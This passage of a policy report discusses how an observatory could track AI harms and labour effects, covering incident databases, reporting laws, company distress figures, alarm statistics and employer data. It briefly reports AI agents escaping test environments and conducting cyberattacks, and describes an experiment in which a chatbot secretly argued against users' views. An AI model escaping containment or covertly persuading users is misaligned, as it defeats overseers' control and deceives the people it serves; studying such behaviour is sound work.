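The OECD tries to adjust for press attention by dividing AI incidents by all AI news, and reports that incidents have fallen as a share of that news. The decline is only partly reassuring, because AI news also includes coverage of product launches and share prices. If that coverage doubled while harm rose by half, the share would still fall.

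*Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026), which considers the issue for insurers, argues that public interest inflates incident counts, while familiarity reduces them because individual failures stop being news. It suggests that under-reporting is probably the larger effect.

### Dividing incidents by users

If AI had 300 million users in 2024, roughly ChatGPT's weekly audience at the end of that year, AIID's 233 incidents would come to 0.78 per million users. The table shows the rate for 2025 under three assumptions about user growth.

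| Users in 2025 | Incidents in 2025 | Incidents per million users | Change in the rate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 375 million | 362 | 0.97 | +24% |
| 466 million | 362 | 0.78 | None |
| 800 million | 362 | 0.45 | −42% |

ChatGPT had about 800 million weekly users by October 2025, so the last row may be the closest. In that case, the total number of people harmed would still have risen even though the rate fell. Regulators can use the rate to help judge how safe a typical user is, while hospitals and police forces need the total to estimate their workload.

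The number of users is also the wrong denominator for many incident rates. Someone whose voice a fraudster has cloned may never have used AI, and a robotaxi's crashes should be divided by the miles it drives. Use of a chatbot can double in a year without any new users if existing users spend twice as long on it. Atherton and McGregor advise against using incident counts as safety rates without a defensible measure of exposure.

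The same problem affects comparisons between companies. *Whose Risks Count?* (2026), which matched 1,901 incidents to company filings, links OpenAI to more incidents than any company that files with the US securities regulator except Alphabet, Google's parent. At least eight of the 11 incidents in AIID's latest group on chatbots and self-harm or violence involve ChatGPT or its underlying model. Since ChatGPT is the most widely used chatbot, it would probably appear in the most incidents even if all chatbots were equally safe.

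*AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (2026) proposes borrowing methods from disease surveillance. Its model divides the number of incidents by a measure of exposure chosen for each type of system, estimates how many recent incidents have not been reported yet, and uses Google searches to separate changes in risk from changes in public attention. The last step could hide a real increase in harm, because people also search more when harm is increasing.

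### How drug regulators search voluntary reports

Medicines regulators have worked with incomplete reports for decades. Britain's Yellow Card scheme, which began in 1964 after the thalidomide disaster, lets doctors and patients report suspected side effects. The US Food and Drug Administration runs a similar system. Hazell and Shakir reviewed 37 studies in 2006 and found that a median of 94 per cent of side effects went unreported.

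Regulators therefore don't treat the number of reports as the number of injuries. They look for a drug whose reports contain an unusually large share of one side effect. A common measure is the proportional reporting ratio:

PRR = [a / (a + b)] / [c / (c + d)]

Here a is the number of reports that link the drug to the side effect and b is the number of other reports about the drug, while c and d are the same counts for all other drugs.

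An observatory could apply this method to chatbots. Suppose 24 of a database's 200 reports about one chatbot involve self-harm, as do 40 of its 1,000 reports about other chatbots. The shares are 12 and 4 per cent, so the ratio is 3. If press interest doubled reports of every kind about every chatbot, the ratio would still be 3. A rule from Britain's medicines regulator flags a drug for review when there are at least three reports, the ratio is at least 2 and the difference is unlikely to be due to chance. The chatbot would meet all three conditions.

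The ratio avoids the need to count users, but it would rise with no change in harm if one chatbot's self-harm cases attracted unusual press coverage. It would also rise if the company fixed half of the chatbot's other faults, because 24 of 112 reports is 21 per cent. Regulators therefore treat a high ratio as a reason to investigate, often with medical records.

AI incident reports are much harder to search in this way. Drug reports name the product and use standard medical terms, while news stories often leave out which AI tool was involved. AIID's rules forbid editors from guessing the tool in the Sullivan & Cromwell case. A company can also replace the model behind a chatbot without changing the chatbot's name, whereas a tablet stays the same. Drug companies are legally required to pass on the serious reports they receive, and until recently AI companies had no similar duty.

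### Legal duties to report

The EU and two American states now have laws that require some AI companies to report incidents or related figures. The table summarizes these laws as of December 2026.

| Law | Who reports | What they report | Deadline | Start date |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| EU AI Act, most powerful general-purpose models | Developers, to the EU's AI Office | Serious incidents | Without undue delay | August 2025 |
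| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | Providers, to national authorities | Serious incidents | 15 days; 10 for a death; 2 for severe disruption of critical infrastructure | December 2027 for most systems |
| California SB 53 | Developers of the most advanced models, to the state emergency office | Critical safety incidents | 15 days; 24 hours if people are in imminent danger | January 2026 |
| New York RAISE Act | Large developers of such models, to the state | Safety incidents | 72 hours | January 2027 |
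| California SB 243 | Operators of companion chatbots, to the state suicide prevention office | Number of referrals to crisis services | Once a year | July 2027 |

The delay in the second row affects the widest range of uses. High-risk systems include software that screens job applicants, marks exams or assesses benefit claims. Mills (2026), in *EU AI Act Gives Deployers 16-Month Compliance Reprieve*, reports that a new regulation moved the compliance deadline for most of them from August 2026 to 2 December 2027. The duty to report applies only to systems that count as high-risk, so it will probably have little effect before then. The European Parliament adopted the delay in June 2026 as part of a package that Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, criticises as mainly a way to buy time.

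The duty on general-purpose models already has some force, because the AI Office gained its enforcement powers on 2 August 2026. In November the Commission was questioning OpenAI and Anthropic about safety incidents (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*). By early December it was preparing formal investigations, according to the OECD's summary of news reports. Both companies had reported that their AI agents escaped test environments and carried out cyberattacks.

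Official incident reports could contain far more detail than news stories. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025) quotes a draft of the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI models, which asked companies to reconstruct the chain of events and analyse the root cause, including what the AI system produced. These reports go to the authorities, and the public will see little of them, although California's emergency office must publish anonymised summaries every year from 2027.

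The legal definitions are also narrow. California's SB 53 covers catastrophic risks, such as an event that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people. The EU's definition is broader and includes serious harm to one person's health and breaches of fundamental rights. But it still requires an identifiable event, so a company would not have to report that millions of its users had gradually become lonelier.

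### Harms that never become an incident

*Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* (2026) examined 1,331 AI incidents involving children from three public databases. It warns that slow harms, such as dependency and subtle persuasion, rarely produce an event that anyone can report. The AI Incident Database (AIID) excludes most of them by design, because its editors file studies of general patterns separately as "issues".

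Slow harms sometimes enter a database when someone sues. On 1 December 2026 the OECD logged an incident after parents in eight US states sued Google, alleging that its Gemini AI tools in schools were eroding children's critical thinking. The database recorded the incident on the day the lawsuit made news, by which time the harm had been building for months or years if the parents are right. Because the entry rests on their allegation, it may also describe a harm that did not happen.

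### What companies disclose about distress and reliance

AI companies can detect signs of distress that no database of news reports could capture. In October 2025 OpenAI estimated that 0.15 per cent of ChatGPT's roughly 800 million weekly users, or about 1.2 million people, had conversations in a given week with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent. It estimated that the same percentage showed signs of heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT, and that 0.07 per cent, or about 560,000 people, showed possible signs of psychosis or mania.

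In its latest three months, AIID listed 11 incidents involving chatbots and self-harm or violence. The two sources measure different things. The 1.2 million figure is 0.15 per cent of ChatGPT's weekly users, and it does not mean that ChatGPT harmed anyone. About one American adult in 20 has serious thoughts of suicide in a year, so a product used by hundreds of millions will have many users in crisis, and it may have helped some of them. But a rise from 0.15 to 0.20 per cent would add 400,000 people a week, and AIID might not show it.

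OpenAI warned that small differences in measurement can greatly change estimates of something so rare. If its software wrongly flagged one in 1,000 unaffected users, its estimate would be about 0.1 percentage points too high. An observatory would need OpenAI to keep using the same method and report any changes to it.

In January 2026, Anthropic published a study of about 1.5 million Claude conversations. Researchers looked for conversations that could leave users less able to judge for themselves, for example because Claude confirmed a false belief. They found severe potential to distort the user's view of reality in about one in 1,300 conversations. Moderate and severe cases became more common between late 2024 and late 2025, though the researchers could not say why.

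The two companies' figures can't be compared because OpenAI counted users per week and Anthropic counted conversations. One in 1,300 conversations would mean 0.08 per cent of users if each had one conversation a week, but could mean as much as 0.8 per cent if each had ten. Companies could fix this by reporting both units.

Company data, however complete, would not show whether chatbots make people lonelier. OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab ran a four-week trial with nearly 1,000 people in 2025 and found that those who used ChatGPT most were lonelier and more dependent on it. But the participants chose how much to use it, so loneliness may have led to heavy use. Telling which caused the other would require assigning people to different amounts of use, or following the same people from before they started.

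### Effects on learning

Learning is easier to test because students can sit an exam without AI. Hamsa Bastani and colleagues gave nearly 1,000 Turkish high school students different kinds of help with maths practice. Students with an ordinary chatbot did 48 per cent better on the practice problems than students without a chatbot, but 17 per cent worse on a later exam taken without AI. Students with a version designed to give hints instead of answers did 127 per cent better in practice and about as well in the exam as students who had practised without a chatbot.

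A school that tracked only homework marks would therefore see an improvement while its students learned less. The experiment used a 2023 chatbot and covered only a few lessons, so it can't show what years of use would do. It does show that an observatory needs results from supervised tests taken without AI, and a record of how students used AI beforehand, because coursework grades would mislead if AI use were rising.

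### Why a poll would miss covert persuasion

In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) tested the fear that companies could quietly use chatbots to change their users' opinions. They built their own chatbot and recruited registered voters in California, Florida and South Dakota, who used it for four weeks before the experiment began.

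They then randomly divided 3,160 people into three groups for eight weeks. For one group, the chatbot had secret instructions to argue against each person's existing view of universal basic income, a regular government payment to everyone, whenever the subject came up naturally. The other two groups used an ordinary chatbot. At the end, people in one of these groups also had a single conversation with a chatbot that openly tried to change their minds.

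Eight weeks of covert persuasion shifted opinion by 0.034 standard deviations on a three-question scale, which was barely statistically significant. Support for a payment of $1,500 a month shifted by about 1 percentage point (95 per cent confidence interval −1.6 to +3.7), which could mean no change at all, whereas the single open conversation shifted support by 21 points.

The covert effect was small partly because the chatbot rarely had a chance to bring up basic income. It did so in about 3.4 per cent of conversations, and four in ten people in the group never encountered the subject, even after the researchers added economic news and suggested topics to encourage it. But low exposure does not fully explain the small effect, because people who had more than twice as many persuasive conversations as the others did not change their minds any more.

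Two ordinary polls of 1,000 people each would miss a 1-point shift, because the margin of error on the change between them is about 4.4 points. For an 80 per cent chance of detecting that shift, each poll would need about 39,000 people. If the chatbot shifted its users by 1 point but only 40 per cent of voters used it, the national shift would be 0.4 points, and each poll would need about 245,000 people. Velez and colleagues knew exactly which participants had used the altered chatbot, yet detected no effect on views about basic income in any of seven weekly surveys.

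A poll also has no comparison group, so if support for basic income rose by a point, the cause might be a speech or a bad month for jobs. And because a campaign like this one argues against each person's existing view, some people would move towards basic income and others away from it. The average could stay the same while many people changed their minds.

The participants' opinion of the chatbot changed more than their opinion of basic income. Those in the covert group were 0.128 standard deviations more likely than the ordinary-chatbot group to think it was trying to persuade them. An observatory comparing users of an altered and an unaltered chatbot would need roughly 1,000 people in each group to detect that difference, but about 13,600 to detect the shift in opinion on basic income. Asking people whether their chatbot seems biased could therefore be the more sensitive test, although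 users may also call a chatbot biased for giving accurate answers they dislike.

A company might achieve a larger effect than the experiment did, because Velez and colleagues gave the chatbot restrained instructions on a single, little-discussed issue and did not train the model to be more persuasive. When they paid participants to discuss social media with a chatbot told to present it favourably, opinion moved by 0.168 standard deviations, and part of the effect remained three weeks later. Even a 1-point shift could decide a close election. But opportunities to influence voters this way seem to be rare. Velez and colleagues cite Anthropic's estimate that elections and voting made up about 0.5 per cent of American conversations with Claude in late September 2026.

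### Social indicators that an observatory could collect now

Velez and colleagues suggest that outsiders could audit chatbots' answers for covert persuasion, since it has to appear there. An observatory could put the same few hundred questions to each major chatbot every week and compare the replies over time. It wouldn't need the companies' permission to begin, or access to anyone's private conversations. A sudden change in how one chatbot described a policy would be visible within days, long before any change in public opinion.

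The table lists this and other indicators that need no new technology.

| Indicator | What it could reveal | Main weakness |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Weekly audits with fixed questions | A change in how a chatbot treats a political issue | Users may get different, personalised answers |
| Survey of the same people every three months on chatbot use, loneliness and time with friends | Growing emotional reliance | People may not report their use accurately |
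| Crisis-line contacts in which the caller mentions a chatbot | Distress that chatbots worsen or fail to relieve | Staff must ask everyone the same question |
| Companies' weekly rates of users in distress | Changes among people who never seek help | Companies choose the definitions |
| Yearly supervised tests without AI, with questions on AI use | Effects on learning | Results take a year |
| Bank and police reports of fraud involving cloned voices or faces | Growth in a common kind of AI misuse | Victims may not know that AI was involved |

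The survey should start first, because nobody can later reconstruct how lonely people were before they began using a chatbot. It should follow the same people over time, so that the observatory can compare those who start using a chatbot heavily with similar people who don't. If it surveyed different people each year and found that chatbot users were lonelier than the year before, it couldn't tell whether existing users had become lonelier or lonelier people had taken up chatbots.

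Even then, people who take up chatbots may differ from others in ways the survey doesn't measure, such as having recently divorced. The observatory could reduce this problem by paying a random half of willing participants to stop using chatbots for a month, as researchers have done with Facebook. Such a trial could measure short-term effects on loneliness, but it would provide little evidence about the effects of relying on a chatbot since childhood.

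Crisis lines would be the cheapest source to add. One question, such as whether the caller had talked to a chatbot about the same problem, would give a monthly figure from people in serious difficulty. The share answering yes would rise as more people used chatbots, even if chatbots did no harm, so the observatory would have to compare it with the share of the population that uses them for emotional support. From July 2027 it could also compare callers' answers with the referrals that companion chatbot companies must report to California.

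## Deciding when a change counts as a warning

An observatory that collected even half of the indicators described so far would see something unusual every month. Adverts for paralegals might drop while unemployment claims stayed flat, or one chatbot might start answering a question about immigration differently. Most of these changes would mean nothing, so the observatory has to choose what to watch and decide beforehand how big a change must be before it warns anyone.

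### Which indicators to watch

Participants in the Brussels workshop of June 2026 gave the highest priority to junior vacancies, AI exposure and adoption by occupation, AI-driven changes in firms' structure, and labour's share of GDP. According to Goodger and Wierzbicka, they also warned that even these indicators vary greatly in how reliable their sources are and how firmly changes can be attributed to AI.

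Only junior vacancies are likely to give an early warning, though exposure and adoption can help an observatory decide whose vacancies to follow.

Changes in firms' structure come closest to showing displacement. A law firm that used to hire two trainees for every partner and now hires one has changed in the way people fear. But official statistics don't include such ratios, and counting only changes "that AI has caused" requires knowing the cause, which is the hardest thing to establish. An observatory could instead track the ratio of junior to senior staff in payroll records and leave the cause to a separate study.

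Labour's share of GDP changes late and for many reasons. The Stanford Digital Economy Lab's monthly dashboard, *Tracking the economic singularity*, follows its counterpart, the share of income that goes to owners of capital. That share was rising long before generative AI, so a further rise is weak evidence of AI's effect.

Unlike the workshop, Massenkoff and McCrory, the economists at Anthropic, gave priority to unemployment because it captures harm most directly. They argue that a fall in adverts for one exposed job may not need a government response, because openings in a related job may make up for it. This is a good reason not to act on vacancies alone, but an observatory should still watch them, because unemployment is slow to change and doesn't count graduates who are waiting tables. A fall in junior vacancies could start an investigation. Before calling it displacement, the observatory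 would need evidence of harm, such as more young people out of work or in jobs far below their qualifications.

### Twenty false alarms a month

Researchers often accept a result if chance alone would produce it no more than 5 per cent of the time. That standard works reasonably well for testing one idea, but an observatory would be testing hundreds of occupations. If it checked 400 of them every month at the 5 per cent level, about 20 would set off an alarm each month even if AI had affected none of them. If work for translators really did collapse, that alarm would be hard to tell from the false ones.

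A stricter test would raise fewer false alarms but miss more real falls. To have only one false alarm every 20 months across all 400 occupations, the observatory would have to test each one at the 0.0125 per cent level. A fall would then have to reach 3.66 standard errors instead of 1.645. For software developers in their early twenties, the fall needed in a single month of the household survey would rise from about 37 per cent to about 83 per cent.

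Testing fewer occupations produces fewer false alarms. If the observatory chose 20 in advance because they rank high on several measures of exposure and use, it would get about one false alarm a month at the 5 per cent level. But it would miss any change in the other 380, including occupations that the exposure scores had wrongly rated as safe.

If real disruptions are rare, even a good alarm is usually wrong when it goes off. Suppose 50 of 1,000 suspected disruptions are real, and an alarm catches 80 per cent of the real ones but also goes off for 10 per cent of the others. It will give 40 correct alarms and 95 false ones, so only about 30 per cent of its alarms will be correct.

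How often an alarm is right depends heavily on what share of suspected disruptions is real, which nobody knows. If 20 per cent were real, the same alarm would be right two-thirds of the time. Reducing false alarms also helps more than catching more real disruptions. Halving false alarms would raise the share of alarms that are right from 30 to 46 per cent, while catching every real disruption would raise it only to 34 per cent.

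A 30 per cent chance of a real disruption justifies phoning some employers, but not starting a retraining programme. If a second alarm with the same error rates also went off, the chance would rise to 77 per cent, but requiring both alarms would catch only 64 per cent of real disruptions. This calculation assumes the alarms' errors are independent. Alarms based on job adverts and payrolls could both go off wrongly at the end of a hiring boom, because both measures would fall whatever AI was doing.

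### Keeping a running total

A test that looks at one month at a time wastes information. If firms hire slightly fewer junior accountants than normal for a year, no single month may look odd, but twelve in a row should. The statistician E.S. Page published a test for this kind of change in 1954, and factories use it for quality control. The cumulative sum test, or CUSUM, keeps a running total of the shortfalls. Bourazas (2026), in *Statistical Process Control*, a university course, gives the formula, which looks like this when the change of interest is a fall:

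S(t) = max(0, S(t−1) + z(t) − k)

Here z is how far this month's figure is below normal, measured in standard deviations of its usual variation, and S starts at zero. The allowance k is usually half the size of the change the observatory wants to detect, and subtracting it each month keeps S near zero when nothing has changed. Because S can't go below zero, a good year doesn't offset a bad one that follows it. The alarm goes off when S exceeds a threshold, h.

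The table applies the formula to 12 random readings from a textbook chapter, *Time Weighted Control Charts in Phase II*, treated here as monthly shortfalls in junior hiring in one occupation. The first seven readings vary around the normal level. From month 8, they come from a distribution centred about 1.3 standard deviations below that level. The allowance is 0.5.

| Month | Shortfall z | Running total S |
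| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | −1.96 | 0 |
| 2 | 1.24 | 0.74 |
| 3 | 0.25 | 0.49 |
| 4 | 2.14 | 2.13 |
| 5 | −0.95 | 0.67 |
| 6 | −0.03 | 0.14 |
| 7 | 0.50 | 0.14 |
| 8 | 1.95 | 1.59 |
| 9 | 1.89 | 2.98 |
| 10 | 1.86 | 4.35 |
| 11 | 1.14 | 4.98 |
| 12 | 1.43 | 5.91 |

No single month is 3 standard deviations below normal, the usual limit in factories, so a test that checks each reading separately would never have given a warning. The running total passes 5 in month 12.

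A lower threshold would have raised the alarm earlier, but it would also have caused more false alarms. The next table uses three thresholds from Bourazas for an allowance of 0.5. It also shows the average wait for an alarm after a lasting fall of one standard deviation, calculated with an approximation from the same course.

| Threshold h | False alarms in one occupation | False alarms across 400 occupations | Average wait for a real alarm | Alarm in the example |
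| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2.225 | One every 50 months | 8 a month | 4.8 months | Month 9 |
| 3.502 | One every 200 months | 2 a month | 7.4 months | Month 10 |
| 5.071 | One every 1,000 months | 0.4 a month | 10.5 months | Month 12 |

In month 4 the total reached 2.13, just short of setting off a false alarm at the lowest threshold. Using the highest threshold instead cuts false alarms by a factor of 20 and adds less than six months to the wait for a warning. The longer wait seems worthwhile for small groups of workers, since the household survey could take years to confirm a change among them.

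The running total is much better than single readings at detecting small, lasting changes. For a shift of one standard deviation, *Time Weighted Control Charts in Phase II* gives an average wait of 10 readings for the running total with a threshold of 5, against 44 for the single-reading test. The running total also has fewer false alarms. The single-reading test is slightly faster for a shift of three standard deviations, so an observatory could run both and use single readings to catch sudden shocks like March 2020. Both are slow to detect gradual erosion. The running total takes an average of 38 readings to detect a shift of half a standard deviation, which is more than three years of monthly data.

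### Why labour data set off more alarms

These waiting times assume that each month's reading is independent of the last, which is rarely true of jobs data. Bourazas shows that if successive readings have a correlation of 0.5, a test designed to give one false alarm every 200 months gives one every 38 months.

Some published series are far more correlated than that. The Canaries Dashboard compares each month with the same month a year earlier, so two successive readings share 11 of their 12 months of change. Its 34 consecutive months of decline for young workers in exposed jobs therefore provide much less evidence than 34 independent readings would. The standard remedy is to model how each month normally depends on earlier ones, then run the test on the model's prediction errors.

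The test also assumes that random variation stays the same size. But the falling response rate of the American household survey has increased its chance error by about a sixth. If that error accounted for all the normal variation in a series, a test set for one false alarm every 200 months would give one about every 85 months, by the same approximation. An observatory would have to reset its thresholds whenever a survey's quality changed.

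A running total is a poor guide to when a change began. The usual estimate is the month after the total was last zero. In the example, that is month 2, which is six months too early. An error that large could change whether a decline appears to start before or after ChatGPT's release.

### Publishing the method first

Anyone who searches enough occupations, age groups and start dates will find a decline somewhere. Publishing the method before looking at the results removes much of the freedom to pick whichever combination shows one. Massenkoff and McCrory published their measure of observed exposure and their test for unemployment while any effects were still small. They hoped this would identify disruption more reliably than an analysis made afterwards.

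An observatory should publish its occupations, comparison group, thresholds and definition of normal, which can change the result a great deal. Relative to the least exposed jobs, young workers' employment in the most exposed jobs is about 17 points below its 2018–19 level and about 30 points below its mid-2020 peak. An observatory that picked its starting point after seeing the data could report either figure.

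According to the Stanford Digital Economy Lab and ADP Research, the Canaries Dashboard moves its five-year window forward each month, which changes the firms in the sample, and a later version will use a larger, reweighted sample. These changes may well be improvements, but a new method could start or end a warning even if the job market hasn't changed. The observatory should keep a frozen copy of the data behind every warning and, when it changes methods, run the old and new ones together for several months.

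### Dates and jobs that AI could not have affected

The observatory can also run its test on a period when AI could not have been the cause. If it treats November 2018 as ChatGPT's release date and exposed workers still fall behind, the test is detecting something other than AI. Such checks have already been useful, since both the payroll study and California's comparison of graduates' claims show groups diverging before ChatGPT's release.

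Few such periods are available. The payroll comparison now runs for 43 months, from November 2022 to June 2026. The ADP panel that starts in 2018 contains only one earlier, non-overlapping period of that length, and that period includes the pandemic.

An observatory could get many more trials of its test by running it every month on a hundred or so occupations that AI barely affects, such as roofers, cooks and lifeguards. If alarms were as common in these occupations as among programmers and call-centre staff, they would not be evidence of AI's effects. The alarm rate in the barely affected occupations would also be a better estimate of the false-alarm rate than any formula, because it comes from real data, including revisions and seasonal quirks. But construction and catering jobs respond to different shocks from office jobs, so this check can't rule out a downturn specific to offices as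 the cause of an alarm.

### Replaying past shocks

An observatory can test whether a method would have warned people in time by running it on data from past shocks. For example, it could use data from the early 2000s, when American factories lost jobs to Chinese imports, and count the months between the method's alarm and the first clear change in official statistics. It should also count false alarms in quiet years. The test has to use the figures as agencies first published them, because later revisions contain information that nobody had at the time.

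Earlier research gives good reason to test an alarm by replaying past shocks. Massenkoff and McCrory point out that studies of industrial robots reached opposite conclusions about employment, and that economists still dispute how many jobs were lost to Chinese competition. These disputes also limit what a replay can prove, because an observatory can't score its alarm against a shock whose size and timing remain uncertain.

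The pandemic has no such problem, but it is too easy a test. Unemployment jumped so sharply in early 2020 that almost any method would have caught it. Massenkoff and McCrory think AI's effects might look more like those of the internet or of trade with China. California's researchers tested unemployment claims on six known layoffs, which were also sudden. A method tested only on sudden events could still miss a slow change that takes a decade.

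There are also few past shocks to learn from. If an observatory has data on four shocks and adjusts its thresholds until they catch all four, that doesn't show that the thresholds would catch a new one. It could instead set the thresholds using two of the shocks and test them on the other two.

### One index or a panel of indicators

The observatory could combine its indicators into a single index, for instance by averaging how far each one is from normal. An index is easy to publish and follow, but averaging can hide a large change in one indicator. If junior hiring in exposed jobs were 3 standard deviations below normal while unemployment claims, layoffs and total employment were all normal, the average would be only 0.75, which would be easy to miss. The American evidence in late 2026 looks roughly like this, with a change concentrated in one group.

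An index that followed its worst component would avoid this problem but would give false alarms too often. With four independent indicators, each tested at the 5 per cent level, the chance of at least one false alarm in any given month is 19 per cent.

The Stanford Digital Economy Lab tracks 12 indicators, including productivity, real interest rates and electricity generation, to detect explosive economic growth driven by AI without depending too much on any one measure. For each indicator, the lab uses data up to 2019 to simulate how much it would normally vary. A reading at or above the 80th percentile of the simulations counts as mild evidence, and one at or above the 95th as strong. In July 2026, two indicators showed strong evidence, four showed mild evidence and six were neutral, and the lab saw no decisive evidence of a transformation.

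Six of the 12 indicators are in the mild category or above, compared with about 2.4 expected by chance. But several measure nearly the same thing, such as computing equipment and software as shares of business capital. The rule also compares recent readings with each indicator's 2010 level, not with its earlier trend projected forward. The lab chose this deliberately so that a lasting trend counts as evidence. The strong category therefore contains two indicators that have been rising since before generative AI: capital's share of income, and the share of software and research in business assets. An observatory meant to give early warning would do better to look for departures from the earlier trend. It would also need different indicators, because none of the 12 counts jobs.

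Experts who read a panel can allow for things a formula leaves out, such as a strike or the Census Bureau's change from "AI" to "Super Intelligence" in its survey. But they tend to be slow. The committee of economists that dates American recessions did not announce until December 2008 that a recession had begun in December 2007. Experts can also find a reason to dismiss almost any reading, especially if their employer would like them to.

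The best arrangement is probably a fixed threshold for each indicator and a panel of experts who review every crossing. The observatory would publish each crossing automatically, and the experts would have to explain publicly within 30 days whether they consider it a warning. A crossing in one source would lead to an investigation, but a warning would require a second source that measures the change independently.

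### The kinds of evidence compared

Chopra and colleagues argue that by the time a disruption appears in official statistics, governments may be committing billions to training for skills that AI has already displaced. This is a good reason to use early evidence, but the earliest kinds are usually the hardest to link to job losses, as the table shows.

| Evidence | Lead time | Coverage | Attribution to AI | Main blind spot |
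| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Exposure scores | Possibly years, but with no date | Nearly every occupation | None; they estimate what AI could do | Whether employers adopt AI |
| AI usage records | Days for changes in use, once companies publish them | One company's users | Direct for use, none for job losses | People whom AI has replaced |
| Payroll records | Months, or longer for small groups | Millions of workers, mostly at larger firms | Moderate, from comparing ages, jobs and firms | New firms and the self-employed |
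| Job adverts | Months, if hiring follows | Mostly office work | Weak | Adverts for jobs that employers don't fill |
| Unemployment claims | None so far, but more detail by occupation | Every claim in a state | Weak | People whom nobody hired |
| Layoff notices | Two or three months before the first claims | Large layoffs | The employer's own account | Attrition and small layoffs |
| Surveys of firms and workers | Weeks for adoption, little for jobs | The whole economy, with many refusals | The respondent's own judgement | Jobs that firms never created |
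| Online discussion | One to seven months, on weak evidence | People who post online | None | Whether jobs will rise or fall |
| Incident databases | Varies, as most of these harms have no official series | Harms that make the news | A judgement on each case | Gradual harm |

Payroll records have the best balance of speed, detail and attribution. Exposure scores, usage records and job adverts are most useful for deciding which part of the payroll to examine. Unemployment claims and surveys are most useful for checking whether a fall in hiring has turned into something worse.

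### Where the current readings agree

None of these sources shows widespread displacement so far. Total employment in the payroll sample has grown, unemployment claims from exposed workers in California have not surged, and unemployment among exposed American workers has not risen relative to others. Nine in ten executives report no effect on their firm's headcount. This evidence comes from four separate kinds of record. Many studies, including those by Anthropic and the Yale Budget Lab, reach the same conclusion from the American household survey, and they should count as one piece of evidence because they share the same data.

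Most sources on young people also indicate that their position in exposed jobs has weakened. The pattern is clearest in the payroll records. The household survey shows fewer young people starting such jobs, and Danish registers show a similar pattern by age. California's claims show no difference by age, but they cover few young people.

### Where they clash

The Census Bureau's national survey shows a much smaller gap than the payroll data. The sources also disagree about the cause of the fall. Danish firms that encouraged staff to use AI changed no differently from other firms, while American firms that adopted it cut junior jobs more than other firms did.

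A newer result supports the view that AI is part of the cause. *No Widespread Displacement* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) reports that employment has fallen among young workers in occupations that rely on knowledge from textbooks and written procedures, and risen among experienced workers in occupations that rely on know-how gained through practice. Higher interest rates would not obviously produce this pattern. The researchers had suggested the AI explanation in 2025, before they tested it, which strengthens the case for it, although the test used an updated version of the same payroll records.

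Surveys of workers give conflicting results even on whether AI use is growing. The Stanford Digital Economy Lab notes that a survey by Hartley and colleagues found that the share of people using generative AI for work had fallen, while Gallup and another team found continued growth towards 50 per cent. If an observatory required rising adoption before it would attribute a fall in hiring to AI, its conclusion would depend on which survey it used.

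The evidence conflicts most on employers' stated reasons for job cuts. No New York layoff notice lists AI as a reason, but companies blamed AI for about a fifth of the job cuts they announced nationally this year. Neither figure should count towards a warning until someone has checked it against other records.

A single source can give conflicting signals from one month to the next. ADP Research reported that employment in highly exposed occupations, across all ages, was 0.2 per cent lower in June 2026 than a year earlier. In July it was 0.1 per cent higher than a year earlier, and the headline of Richardson's update described a slight rise. But employment in the least exposed occupations grew by 0.6 per cent in the year to June and 1.1 per cent in the year to July, so the gap between the two groups widened from 0.8 to 1.0 percentage points. Among 22 to 25-year-olds, the gap narrowed. An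 observatory should not react to either movement without knowing how much these figures usually vary.

By the two-source rule, the evidence in December 2026 justifies a warning about junior hiring in exposed office jobs, because payroll records and the household survey measure the fall separately. It doesn't justify a warning about job losses in general. Both sources would also show a fall if the pandemic hiring boom had ended, so their agreement confirms the fall without identifying AI as the cause. The warning should make clear that the cause is uncertain. An observatory could describe its evidence as Brynjolfsson and colleagues describe their findings, as early, descriptive indicators and not causal estimates.

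## Getting data from AI developers and employers

To find out whether AI is behind the fall in junior hiring, an observatory needs data from both AI developers, which hold most of the records of who uses AI, and employers, which hold the records of who has a job. Most companies that agreed in 2026 to share data can still choose what to hand over.

### Why linked records matter more than either half

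An observatory would ideally have, for each employer, monthly counts of staff by job title and age, the numbers of people hired and leaving, the date the firm began using AI, and the tasks it uses AI for.

Suppose 200 insurers employ 10,000 junior clerks. Half the insurers, which employ half the clerks, start using AI to handle claims. A year later, the industry has 9,000 junior clerks. The table shows three ways this could have happened.

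| Explanation | Clerks at insurers that adopted AI | Clerks at the other insurers |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Insurers with AI replaced clerks | 5,000 to 4,000 | 5,000 to 5,000 |
| Something else hit the whole industry | 5,000 to 4,500 | 5,000 to 4,500 |
| Insurers with AI won clients from the others | 5,000 to 5,000 | 5,000 to 4,000 |

Separate statistics on AI use and employment would look the same in all three cases. Linked records would distinguish them. These records wouldn't prove the cause, but adoption dates would help identify it. If the number of clerks started falling a year before the software was adopted, the software probably wasn't the reason.

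At the Senate hearing in July 2026, Liya Palagashvili of Mercatus, a think tank at George Mason University, recommended linking businesses' survey answers about AI to their hiring and wages, Roll Call reported. She also wanted employers to add occupations to their wage records and new one-person businesses to be counted faster, which could show whether AI is pushing people into freelancing or helping them start businesses on their own.

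The Census Bureau could link its business survey to state wage records without asking companies for anything new. One twelve-week cycle of the survey would provide data on about 120,000 employers, roughly 30,000 of which use AI. Researchers could then follow employment by worker age at firms that use AI and firms that don't. The states supply the wage records under agreements with the bureau, so some might have to approve the new use.

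### Britain's two agreements

Employers that sign the UK government's *AI Adoption Insights agreement* (2026) commit to sharing aggregated data on their use of AI with the AI Economics Institute. The agreement had 33 signatories at its launch in June, according to the UK government's *Government to partner with tech companies, trade unions and industry leaders*. It now has 37, including BT, HSBC and Rolls-Royce.

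The agreement suggests that firms might share examples of how they use AI, how they support their staff and how they have redesigned their processes. Firms are not asked for data on headcount, hiring or job titles. They "remain in control of what they choose to provide", and the government does not expect sensitive or proprietary information.

The law firm CMS's *AI and the workforce* (2026) reports that ministers also want to learn how AI affects employment levels and job quality. Yet a signatory could honour the agreement by supplying only a few case studies. BT, for example, announced in 2023 that it would cut 55,000 jobs by 2030 and that AI would directly replace 10,000 of them. A yearly count of those 10,000 posts by job title would be some of the best evidence of displacement in Britain, but BT has not promised to supply one.

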